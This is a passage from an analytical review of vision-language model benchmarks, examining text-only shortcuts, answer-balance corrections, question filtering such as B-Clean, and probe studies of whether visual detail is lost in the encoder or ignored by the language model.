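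Models prefer some answer positions to others. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on five-option questions, and all eight chose the last option too rarely. GPT-4.1 chose it about 37% less often than it would have without a preference, and chose the first option about 28% more often. The scoring program recorded the first option whenever it found no letter in a reply, which may account for some of the preference for that option. A position preference raises a score only if the right answers are unevenly spread over the positions.

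*Clues in the wording or the options* can give the answer away. When Lin and colleagues had a language model write questions, human reviewers had to deal with ones like "What color is the green tiger in the image?" *MMMU-Pro* (2024) revised MMMU, a set of 11,500 university-level questions. It reports that text-only models answered some questions for which people needed the picture, by combining correlations among the options with what they had learned in training.

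A model can answer some questions from world knowledge, without the picture. If asked where camels live, it can answer "desert" whether or not the photograph shows a desert. If test questions appeared in its training data, the model may also remember the answers.

These routes call for different remedies. Balancing the answers removes the advantage of guessing frequent ones but doesn't help with leaked questions. Writing new questions avoids leaks but may repeat the old patterns. The routes also differ in how much they count against a model. Using knowledge about camels is sensible when a photograph is blurred, but remembering a test answer is useless outside the test.

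Even carefully written questions can sometimes be answered without the image. *MicroVQA* (2025) reports that twelve experts created its questions about microscope images, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. Asadi and colleagues report counts for three models, which got 32 to 45% of these questions right without the images, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options.

### Balancing the answers

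An early remedy was VQA v2, a 2017 dataset in which Goyal and colleagues paired similar pictures with different answers to the same question. For "Is the banana ripe?", one picture might show a yellow banana and the other a green one. A model that ignores the pictures has to give the same answer to both, so it can get at most one of the two right.

If every yes-or-no question in VQA v2 were paired with a second image that made the opposite answer correct, a model that ignored the image could average no more than 50%. Gat and colleagues found that LXMERT answered 64.6% of these questions correctly when given random images, which suggests that the dataset is not fully balanced.

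The chest X-ray audit shows how strongly the mix of answers affects a score. Lotfinia and colleagues combined questions from three sources with very different shares of Yes answers. Their main text-only control was MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model. The percentages for this control exclude questions it didn't answer.

| Questions | Right answer is Yes | Text-only control | Always Yes | Always No |
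|---|---|---|---|---|
| 452 about a finding that is always present | 100% | 91.8% | 100% | 0% |
| 1,400 about a finding that may be present | 46% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| 696 about whether a sentence fits the X-ray | 17% | 46.1% | 17.2% | 82.8% |

On the first set, the control scored higher than any of the multimodal systems that use the X-ray, and beat Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points. It answered Yes to 92.6% of all questions about findings, and Yes was always right in this set, so its high score isn't evidence that it had any information about the patients. On the nearly balanced set, answering Yes so often put it slightly below the score for always answering No.

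*Balanced accuracy* corrects for the mix of answers by giving both kinds of question equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of Yes questions answered correctly + share of No questions answered correctly) / 2

Any constant answer gets a balanced accuracy of 50%. LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answers Yes, had an ordinary accuracy of 59.7% on the questions about findings and a balanced accuracy of 50.0%. The control's balanced accuracy was 49.4%. It couldn't have done much better or worse, because it received the same words about a patient with pneumonia as about one without it. The pairs in VQA v2 work the same way, except that the two pictures in each pair have to be similar.

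A model can also appear to use the image more than it does when one answer is correct more often than the other. On the questions about sentences, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B were about 29 points more accurate than the control. Most of the sentences contained a deliberate error, so a model could raise its accuracy a lot by answering No more often. The two models were less than one point ahead of the control in balanced accuracy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

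Lotfinia and colleagues then compared the systems on 1,976 questions whose right answer depends on the X-ray. Gemma-4-26B beat the control by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, Qwen3-VL-32B by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. The X-ray therefore helped all three, but less than their accuracies on some of the individual sets would suggest.

A test with equal numbers of Yes and No answers measures use of the image better than an unbalanced one, but it doesn't show how often the model would be right in practice. In a hospital, most patients don't have most findings, and a good reader of medical images takes this into account.

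### Subtracting the level of chance

To remove lucky guesses from the mirage score, suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If *c* is the probability that a guess is right, its accuracy *A* is:

A = k + (1 − k) × c

Solving for *k* gives (A − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the value without images by the value with images cancels the denominator:

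corrected share = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 877 of the 2,000 questions (43.9%) in MedXpertQA-MM, the medical examination benchmark, without images. With images, its accuracy was 65.5%, so its mirage score is 67%. The questions have five options, so *c* is 20%. Subtracting *c* from both accuracies leaves 23.9 and 45.5 points, for a corrected share of 52%.

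The same calculation for all the published counts gives the following results.

| Benchmark | Model | Mirage score | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (5 options) | GPT-5.1 | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (5 options) | GPT-5.1 | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (4 options) | GPT-5.1 | 63% | 45% |
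| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 55% | 35% |

A share above 50% means that the text alone contributed more than the images added. Seven of the nine mirage scores are above 50%, but only five of the corrected shares are. The correction weakens but does not refute the argument that models answer mostly from language, because GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still kept about half or more of their above-chance accuracy without the images. For Gemini-3-Pro, the images added more than the text did on all three benchmarks.

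The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions, where chance accuracy is 50%. A model that scores 75% with images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 80%, but its corrected share is (60 − 50) / (75 − 50), or 40%.

The result also depends on using the right figure for chance. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as having four options per question, the same number as the original MMMU. With ten options, chance would be 10%, and GPT-5.1's corrected share would be 57% instead of 45%. The correction also assumes that a model guesses at random when it is unsure, which is a crude approximation. If the text lets the model rule out three of five options, it will guess correctly between the other two half the time, and the formula counts part of that success as knowledge. If the text makes a wrong option attractive, the model does worse than chance. Always giving the same answer may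 also score higher than random guessing, in which case that score is the better baseline.

### Removing the questions that models can answer

An experimenter can try to remove the questions that don't require the image instead of correcting the score. Asadi and colleagues' procedure, *B-Clean*, keeps only the questions that every model in the comparison got wrong without images. The models then answer those questions with images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and any training data the benchmark has, then also removes the questions that this model answers correctly. Asadi and colleagues did not use this step here.

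The table gives results for three benchmarks. The last three columns show each model's accuracy with images, first on the full benchmark and then on the remaining questions.

| Benchmark | Questions removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 77% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
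| MMMU-Pro | 75% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Many of the removed questions may have needed the image, because B-Clean removes lucky guesses too. If *n* models guess independently among *m* options, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right is:

share removed by luck = 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ

If three models guess at random among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With four options it is 58%. Three models guessing at random would therefore remove about half of MicroVQA, and ten would remove 89%. Real models tend to choose the same wrong answers, so luck probably removes fewer questions than this. But it is still misleading to call all the removed questions compromised, or to say that no model could answer the rest without the image, since the models tested only answered those wrongly in one attempt.

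After cleaning, rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, and Asadi and colleagues suggest that text clues had inflated some of the original scores. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place on both, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed first. The two were then only about 5 questions apart on MMMU-Pro and 10 apart on MedXpertQA-MM, differences that could easily disappear in another run.

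The change on MMMU-Pro is still informative, because GPT-5.1 had been 8 points ahead on the full benchmark. But Gemini-2.5-Pro's results are evidence against explaining the change simply by inflated scores. With images, it got about 68% right both on the questions that B-Clean removed and on those it kept. If clues in the text had raised its original score, it should have done better on the removed questions.

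On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got about 37 of 240 questions right, fewer than the 48 expected from random guessing. Guessing would score this low only about 5% of the time. The way B-Clean selects questions could explain this. If a model ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question, B-Clean would remove every question it got right, and it would score zero on the rest. A model that relies partly on the text keeps some of these wrong answers when it gets the image, so its score can fall below the 20% chance level.

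The cleaned benchmark therefore tests whether the image can correct a wrong first guess. This is useful to know, but correcting a wrong guess is harder than answering a question whose text gives no clue either way.

B-Clean also raises the share of difficult or faulty questions. Suppose 5% of MicroVQA's official answers were wrong and the three models matched them only by luck. About half of these questions would survive the filter, compared with 23% of questions overall. They would then make up 11% of the cleaned set, and better vision would not help a model match their official answers.

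Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that B-Clean may leave in some questions that models could answer from text. They also caution that the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. To reduce the role of luck, an experimenter could ask each question several times without the image, shuffling the options each time, and remove the question only if a model is right every time. A model guessing at random would have a 1 in 3,125 chance of getting a five-option question right five times in a row. This rule would leave in questions where the text only narrows down the options.

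### Writing questions that need the image

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* kept the pictures the same and varied the questions. It used 540 pictures from 21 existing benchmarks, each with its original question. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions per picture. It based three on the original question or on smaller questions about details in the picture. It wrote the fourth from the picture alone, so that the wording would contain as few clues as possible.

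Eleven models answered with the pictures, and six smaller open models also answered without them. The table shows their accuracy on the original questions and on those written from the picture alone, and the share of accuracy each model kept without the picture.

| Model | Original: with picture | Original: without | Share kept | New: with picture | New: without | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
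| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 13% | 42.0% | 3.9% | 9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 13% | 15.9% | 3.7% | 23% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10% | 10.0% | 3.0% | 30% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 7.0% | 15% | 13.2% | 2.4% | 18% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 5.6% | 12% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-11B Vision | 39.8% | 5.4% | 14% | 15.2% | 2.6% | 17% |

These models could answer very few questions correctly without the picture, even the original ones. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that models can answer most visual questions from the text, but it doesn't contradict the results for frontier models. The study didn't run the no-image condition on larger commercial models, partly because of the cost, and those models know more and may guess better. A language model checked only whether each answer matched the correct one, so a model that replied that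 no picture was attached would also have been marked wrong.

The new questions were written to contain fewer clues, but they lowered accuracy with the picture much more than accuracy without it, which was already close to zero. As a result, five of the six models kept a larger share of their accuracy when the picture was removed. Phi-4 kept 30% only because it answered so few of the new questions correctly with the picture. A ratio such as the mirage score can rise because a question is hard as well as because the text reveals the answer.

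The difficulty of the new questions may have little to do with clues in the wording. Human reviewers corrected 43% of the answers Gemini wrote for the questions based on the picture alone, compared with 12 to 22% for the other three kinds. If Gemini often got its own questions wrong, some of them may have been unclear or too demanding.

The study argues that the questions were answerable, because models improved by 8 to 18.5 points when the prompt included related questions and answers. But these examples were about the same picture, so they described part of it in words. The experiment also left out the questions that reviewers had corrected most often, since these had no original question to use as an example.

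The study also trained Qwen3.5-4B on each kind of question by rewarding correct answers. On 100 held-out questions of the hardest kind, accuracy rose from 21.5% to 39.3%. The study describes this as reduced reliance on the text, but better reasoning or formatting could also raise accuracy when the model is given the image. Repeating the no-image condition after training would help distinguish these explanations.

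### Pictures that contradict common sense

Lin and colleagues changed the pictures instead, so that world knowledge would suggest the wrong answer. Their benchmark, ContraSense, contains 4,698 questions about generated pictures, such as a black banana, a floating piano or a cat larger than a house. Each picture comes with six questions, each with five options, on topics such as the objects, their colours and their number. Human reviewers removed questions that a model could answer by logic alone and pictures that didn't match their descriptions. Lin and colleagues also made a comparison set in nearly the same way, with pictures that fit common sense.

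Under the main score, a model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions about it correctly, which makes success by luck very unlikely. GPT-4.1, the best of the eight models, scored 86% on the ordinary set and 60% on ContraSense, while people scored 96% on ContraSense. The other seven models scored 33 to 45 points lower on ContraSense than on the ordinary set.

Lin and colleagues then replaced all the pictures with noise and asked only one of the six questions. In the ordinary set, this question was about common sense, and the models got more than 95% right on average. In ContraSense, it was about the strangest thing in the picture, and the models did much worse.

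The 95% score reflects the design of the dataset. A language model wrote these questions to agree with common sense, so other models could answer them using the same common sense. The result doesn't extend to the ordinary set's other questions, such as how many objects a picture shows, because Lin and colleagues left them out of the noise test.

The lower scores with the real ContraSense pictures are harder to interpret because accuracy does not distinguish between two possible causes of error. When a model calls a black banana yellow, its learned association between bananas and yellow may have overridden the picture, but unusual objects may also be harder for its vision encoder to represent. Counting how often the wrong answer is also the familiar one would help to distinguish these causes, because errors from poor vision alone should spread more evenly over the options.

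Like a benchmark to which B-Clean has been applied, ContraSense penalises guessing from the text more heavily than an ordinary test does. A model that always gives the familiar answer would score below chance on it, although that answer would be right for most photographs. The benchmark measures whether a model follows the picture when it conflicts with expectation. Such conflicts may be rare in ordinary use, but they matter a great deal.

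### Training on the test set

Even if current models do badly without images, a benchmark may contain patterns that a later model could learn. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (Brown et al., 2025) proposes a way for designers to find these patterns before releasing a benchmark. Despite its deliberately provocative title, the paper doesn't recommend training ordinary models on test answers.

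The *Test-set Stress-Test* uses *k*-fold cross-validation. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. The designer divides them into five groups of 200, trains a model on the text and answers of four groups, and tests it on the fifth. The designer repeats this until each group has been the test group once, so every question is answered by a model that wasn't trained on it. If the model does much better than chance, the text must contain patterns that carry over from one question to another. The method gives the whole benchmark a score and each question a bias score, and the designer decides what to do with the flagged questions.

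The usual no-image test depends on what a particular model has already learned, so it can miss patterns that exist only in one benchmark. For example, a question template might have the same answer nine times out of ten. A general model is unlikely to have learned this, but the cross-validated model can learn it from the benchmark's other questions. The small text-only model that beat radiologists on ReXVQA learned such patterns from a separate training set, which many benchmarks don't have.

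The method may miss questions that a frontier model could answer from world knowledge, because a fact that helps with only one question leaves no pattern for a simple model to learn from the others. It also can't detect that a question has leaked into another model's training data. Near-copies of a question can cause the opposite problem if they fall into different groups, because the model may then remember an answer instead of learning a general pattern. A designer would therefore need both this test and the no-image condition on the strongest available models. If a benchmark passed both, a small drop after removing the images would be much better evidence about the model.

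## Whether visual detail is lost in the image encoder or ignored by the language model

If blurring or removing part of an image does not change the model's answer, the vision encoder may have failed to pass the detail on, or the language model may have received it but ignored it. It is also possible that neither failed, because the rest of the image still supported the answer. The difference matters to developers because a better encoder would help only if the encoder is losing the detail.

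Researchers study this with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the input, such as whether a picture is blurred, from a weighted sum of the numbers at one stage of a trained model. If the probe works on new examples, those numbers contain information about the property, although the model may not use it.

### Answers that survive blurring

Zhang defines the *Visual Sensitivity Index* (VSI) as the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities before and after blurring the relevant region. Samples with a VSI below 0.05 count as insensitive. With natural logarithms, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85% gives a VSI of about 0.05, so the model may still have become somewhat less certain of its answer on an insensitive sample.

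Zhang measured the VSI of six models on POPE, MMVP (questions about basic visual features) and HallusionBench, which includes many charts and diagrams. Depending on the model and benchmark, 40 to 97% of samples were insensitive. The share was usually lowest on POPE and highest on HallusionBench, where blurring one part of a chart may remove little information. Zhang reports the share for whole-image blur, the 6% mentioned earlier, only for Qwen3-VL-8B.

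Faulty outputs may have inflated some of the shares. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated a meaningless token on 333 of the 500 POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. Zhang excluded these outputs from the accuracy figures but kept them in the VSI figures. A model that produces the same nonsense before and after the blur counts as insensitive, though the cause may be unrelated to vision.

The models partly agreed on which samples were insensitive. Zhang ranked the samples by VSI for each model and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The mean over all pairs of models was 0.40, with 0.55 on POPE, 0.34 on MMVP and 0.32 on HallusionBench. Zhang concludes that insensitivity is a property of the samples rather than of individual models. If so, it may not be a failure of the models, because some objects are easy to recognise when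 blurred and some answers can be inferred from the rest of the scene. All the models also received the same blurred regions, so a misplaced region would have lowered every model's VSI.

If a low VSI usually meant that a model had ignored evidence it needed, answers with a low VSI should be wrong more often. Zhang tested this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower VSI than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 0.5 by chance. With region blur, the AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.59 for all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the fifth of samples with the lowest VSI wrong and none of the fifth with the highest, but on MMVP it got 15% of the lowest fifth wrong and 25% of the highest.

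VSI predicted errors much better on mathematics and science questions from MMStar, for which Zhang blurred the whole image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had an AUROC of 0.85 on mathematics and 0.87 on science, though with only 34 and 46 questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.29 on mathematics, so its wrong answers tended to have a higher VSI than its right ones. A low VSI alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has made a mistake.

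*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* blurred whole images in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, the three models tested kept the same answer at every blur level on 29 to 48% of questions. When grey squares covered up to three quarters of each image instead, 48 to 65% of answers never changed.

The researchers' main evidence is the accuracy of the answers that did not change when the images were blurred. On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, accuracy on all questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, but 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct. They conclude that the benchmark rewards answers that don't respond to the loss of visual detail.

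A model that answers No when it can't make out the object would produce almost the same figures. Suppose a test has 500 questions whose answer is Yes and 500 whose answer is No, and a model gets 93% of each right with clear images. If it answers No to everything once the images are blurred, its accuracy falls to 50%. The answers that stay the same are the 500 Nos it gave with clear images, and 465 of those (93%) are correct. The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified if the blurred image still contains enough evidence.

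### Whether the encoder registered the blur

Blurring the input affects every later stage of the model, so these results don't show whether the encoder lost the detail or the language model ignored it. Zhang therefore trained linear probes to tell blurred from clean images using each model's encoder output. The images came from 83 POPE and MMVP samples on which Qwen3-VL-8B had a VSI below 0.05. The table compares the probes' accuracy on these samples with their accuracy on high-VSI samples. The last column shows how often the blur changed the model's most probable answer token on the 83 low-VSI samples.

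| Model | Probe accuracy, insensitive samples | Probe accuracy, sensitive samples | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4% | 89.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4% | 88.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.1% | 88.9% | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.2% | 85.9% | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.9% | 90.6% | 10.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 75.3% | 87.6% | 8.4% |

Zhang subtracts the last column from the first and gets a gap of at least 65 points for every model, which would suggest that the encoder detects the change but the information usually doesn't affect the output. The subtraction exaggerates the difference because a probe can be right half the time by chance. The gap would be 39 to 48 points even if the encoders had registered nothing. Qwen3-VL-8B's low rate of changed tokens is also unsurprising, since Zhang chose the samples because that model's output had barely changed. The rates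 for the other five models are more informative.

A more serious problem is that the probe predicts whether the image is blurred, not what the answer is. If the question is whether a photograph contains a bus, a probe may detect a fuzzy patch among sharp edges without any information about buses. If the blurred bus still looks like a bus, the right answer is still Yes, so neither component has failed when the encoder registers the blur and the language model still outputs Yes. Zhang found that the samples ranked in a similar order under weaker and stronger blur, but that doesn't show that the objects had become unrecognisable.

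The pool of 83 samples is also small, and LLaVA-1.5's probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points across the five groups of test images. All six probes were less accurate on the insensitive samples than on the sensitive ones, so the blur was harder to detect in the encoder for the samples where the model's output hardly changed. The blurred regions may have been smaller or less detailed in those images. Either way, part of the lack of response may begin in the encoder.

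Zhang also found 11 samples on which three models were all confidently wrong and had a low VSI, including some where they said a clearly visible object was absent. These are real mistakes, but they don't show which stage failed. If a model already says an object is absent, blurring that object is unlikely to change its answer, whether the encoder missed the object or the language model ignored it.

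A stronger test would remove the object completely, so that the right answer changes, and train the probe to predict whether the object is there. If the probe succeeded while the model kept answering Yes, the language model would be the more likely source of the error.

### Image tokens that grow more alike

Lan and colleagues looked for the loss of visual detail in the encoder. They divided the grid of image tokens into 16 square blocks and measured the cosine similarity between tokens at each layer. In the early layers, tokens from the same block were more alike than tokens from different blocks. This difference shrank in the deeper layers, and by layer 23 the blocks were all about equally similar to one another.

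Lan and colleagues also calculated the *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent ways the tokens differ. It stayed high for the first 12 layers and then dropped sharply. They suggest that if different parts of the picture end up with nearly the same representation, the language model receives less local detail.

However, very similar vectors can still carry different details. Suppose two image tokens share a component of length 10, and each also has a component of length 1 in its own direction. Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, but subtracting the shared component leaves two completely different vectors. Lan and colleagues also averaged the tokens in each block before comparing blocks, which evens out many of the differences and makes the blocks look more alike than their tokens are.

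The drop in effective rank is better evidence, because they subtracted the average token before calculating it. But it doesn't show which details disappeared, and they didn't test whether models or images with more similar tokens are less sensitive to ablation. The targeted removals by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, described earlier, also suggest that a lot of local information survives the encoder.

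The accounts by Zhang and by Lan and colleagues can both be true, because an encoder may lose some fine detail and the language model may ignore some of what remains. Zhang's probes used one summary vector for the whole image, which could still carry some information about blur even if tokens from different places had become alike. The accounts would conflict only if each were meant to explain the whole effect, and neither study has evidence for that.

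### Probing for the answer itself

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes to predict the correct answer instead of the presence of blur. They placed one probe after the encoder, one after the projector and one at the output of the language model, and compared these with the model's written answers. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to check whether a probe could do well merely by learning the task from its training examples. The table gives accuracy for two of their models, with the probes in the first three numeric columns.

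| Task | Model | Encoder | Projector | Language model | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 98.6% | 98.2% | 94.2% | 95.9% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 90.2% | 86.1% | 30.0% | 24.5% |
| Counting from 1 to 4 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
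| | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.4% | 95.7% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Almost all of the loss occurred after the projector, so Chandhok and colleagues attribute it to the language model. This is better evidence than the blur probes provide, because a classifier could get the right answer from the encoder's output.

The large drop for breeds and species may have occurred because the language model could not connect visual details with names, rather than because it ignored those details. A person could likewise see every difference between two albatrosses without knowing which one is the sooty albatross. The probes learned each breed from labelled pictures, but Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA were about dog breeds. They suggest that this training did too little to connect the image tokens with the names. With a larger language model, LLaVA-NeXT's written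 answers about dog breeds improved from 31.0% correct at 7 billion parameters to 49.4% at 34 billion, while the encoder probe stayed at about 90%.

Counting is a fairer test because any language model can produce the words for one to four. Accuracy on counting fell by 12 to 13 points between the encoder and the written answer, a real but much smaller loss.

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the weak point for spatial relations, such as whether a dog is above or to the left of a bench. Probes on the encoders of four models, including CLIP and BLIP-2, chose the right answer out of four only 47 to 50% of the time. But each probe received the average of all the encoder's output vectors, and averaging may remove much of the information about where things are. A model that can attend to each image token separately might still use that information.

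### Following a count through the language model

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* looks for the point inside the language model at which visual detail affects the answer. It uses pairs of pictures from the VLMBias dataset, one ordinary and one edited to contradict a familiar fact. A pair might show an ordinary ostrich and an ostrich with three legs, and the model is asked how many legs the animal in each picture has. Of 197 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 138 correctly for the ordinary picture but only 6 for the edited one. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

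The researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, at each layer of the language model to predict a count from 1 to 9. The probes were slightly more complex than linear ones and were trained on ordinary photographs. When the model gave the familiar count for an edited picture, the probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. In later layers, the probes gave the familiar count a higher probability than the true one.

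This is the most direct evidence that a language model can have the right detail and still give the wrong answer. But it covers only about half to two thirds of the mistakes. In the others, the count may never have reached the language model. Testing several layers also gives the probes several chances to favour the true count.

The researchers then tested which layers influence the answer. They ran the 3-billion-parameter model on the ordinary picture and, at one layer, replaced the vector at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, with the one from the edited picture. They measured how far this moved the log-odds from the familiar count (two legs) towards the edited one (three). The shift was small in the middle layers, then jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 of 36, almost entirely in the attention step. After the last layer it was 0.301.

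The jump shows when the leg count reaches the position that produces the answer, because attention is the step in which one position collects information from others. Before layer 27, the count may have been stored in the image tokens, which the experimenters did not replace. The jump therefore does not show that the earlier layers ignored the count, although the researchers take it as evidence that visual detail has little influence until late in the model.

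The size of the final shift, 0.301, is more revealing because it is the full effect of the edit. Replacing the vector after the last layer replaces everything the answer depends on. The extra leg did affect the output, but it multiplied the odds of three legs over two by only about 1.35 (e^0.301), far too little to overturn a strong expectation.

A different experiment suggests that the encoder supplied enough detail. The researchers trained only the language model further on VLMBias pairs, rewarding correct answers, and accuracy on the pictures they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. The encoder was unchanged, so the improvement can't have come from better encoding. They then put some of the retrained layers into the original model. Replacing only middle layers raised accuracy to 24.3%, and replacing the last 14 to 20 layers produced the largest gains. But the training and test pictures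 came from the same dataset, so the model may have remembered some of them or learned to expect unusual counts.

### Signs of a mirage when the image is present

*Mirage Probes* describes a search for activity that distinguishes answers based on the image from answers the model would have given anyway. The researchers labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and not mirage-like if, without the image, the model pointed out that it was missing or expressed uncertainty for that reason. To keep the topic the same, they paired different wordings of the same question about the same image, where one wording's response was labelled mirage-like and the other's was not.

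Linear probes on the language model's activity with the image present identified the label in 72% of cases for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that received only the words of the responses scored 65% and 52%, so the activity carried some information that this classifier could not get from the wording. Probes that used the difference between the activity with and without the image reached 92% and 77%, but these scores are less impressive than they look because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image.

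The labels also don't reliably show whether the model used the image. A model may answer from the image but guess the same answer from the question alone, and its two matching responses would then count as mirage-like.

The researchers found no sign of the mirage label in the encoder or the projector, but their design makes this result almost inevitable. Both members of a pair have the same picture, and the encoder processes it without the question. Its output is therefore identical for the two labels, however much visual detail the encoder keeps or loses, so the result doesn't show that the cause lies in the language model.
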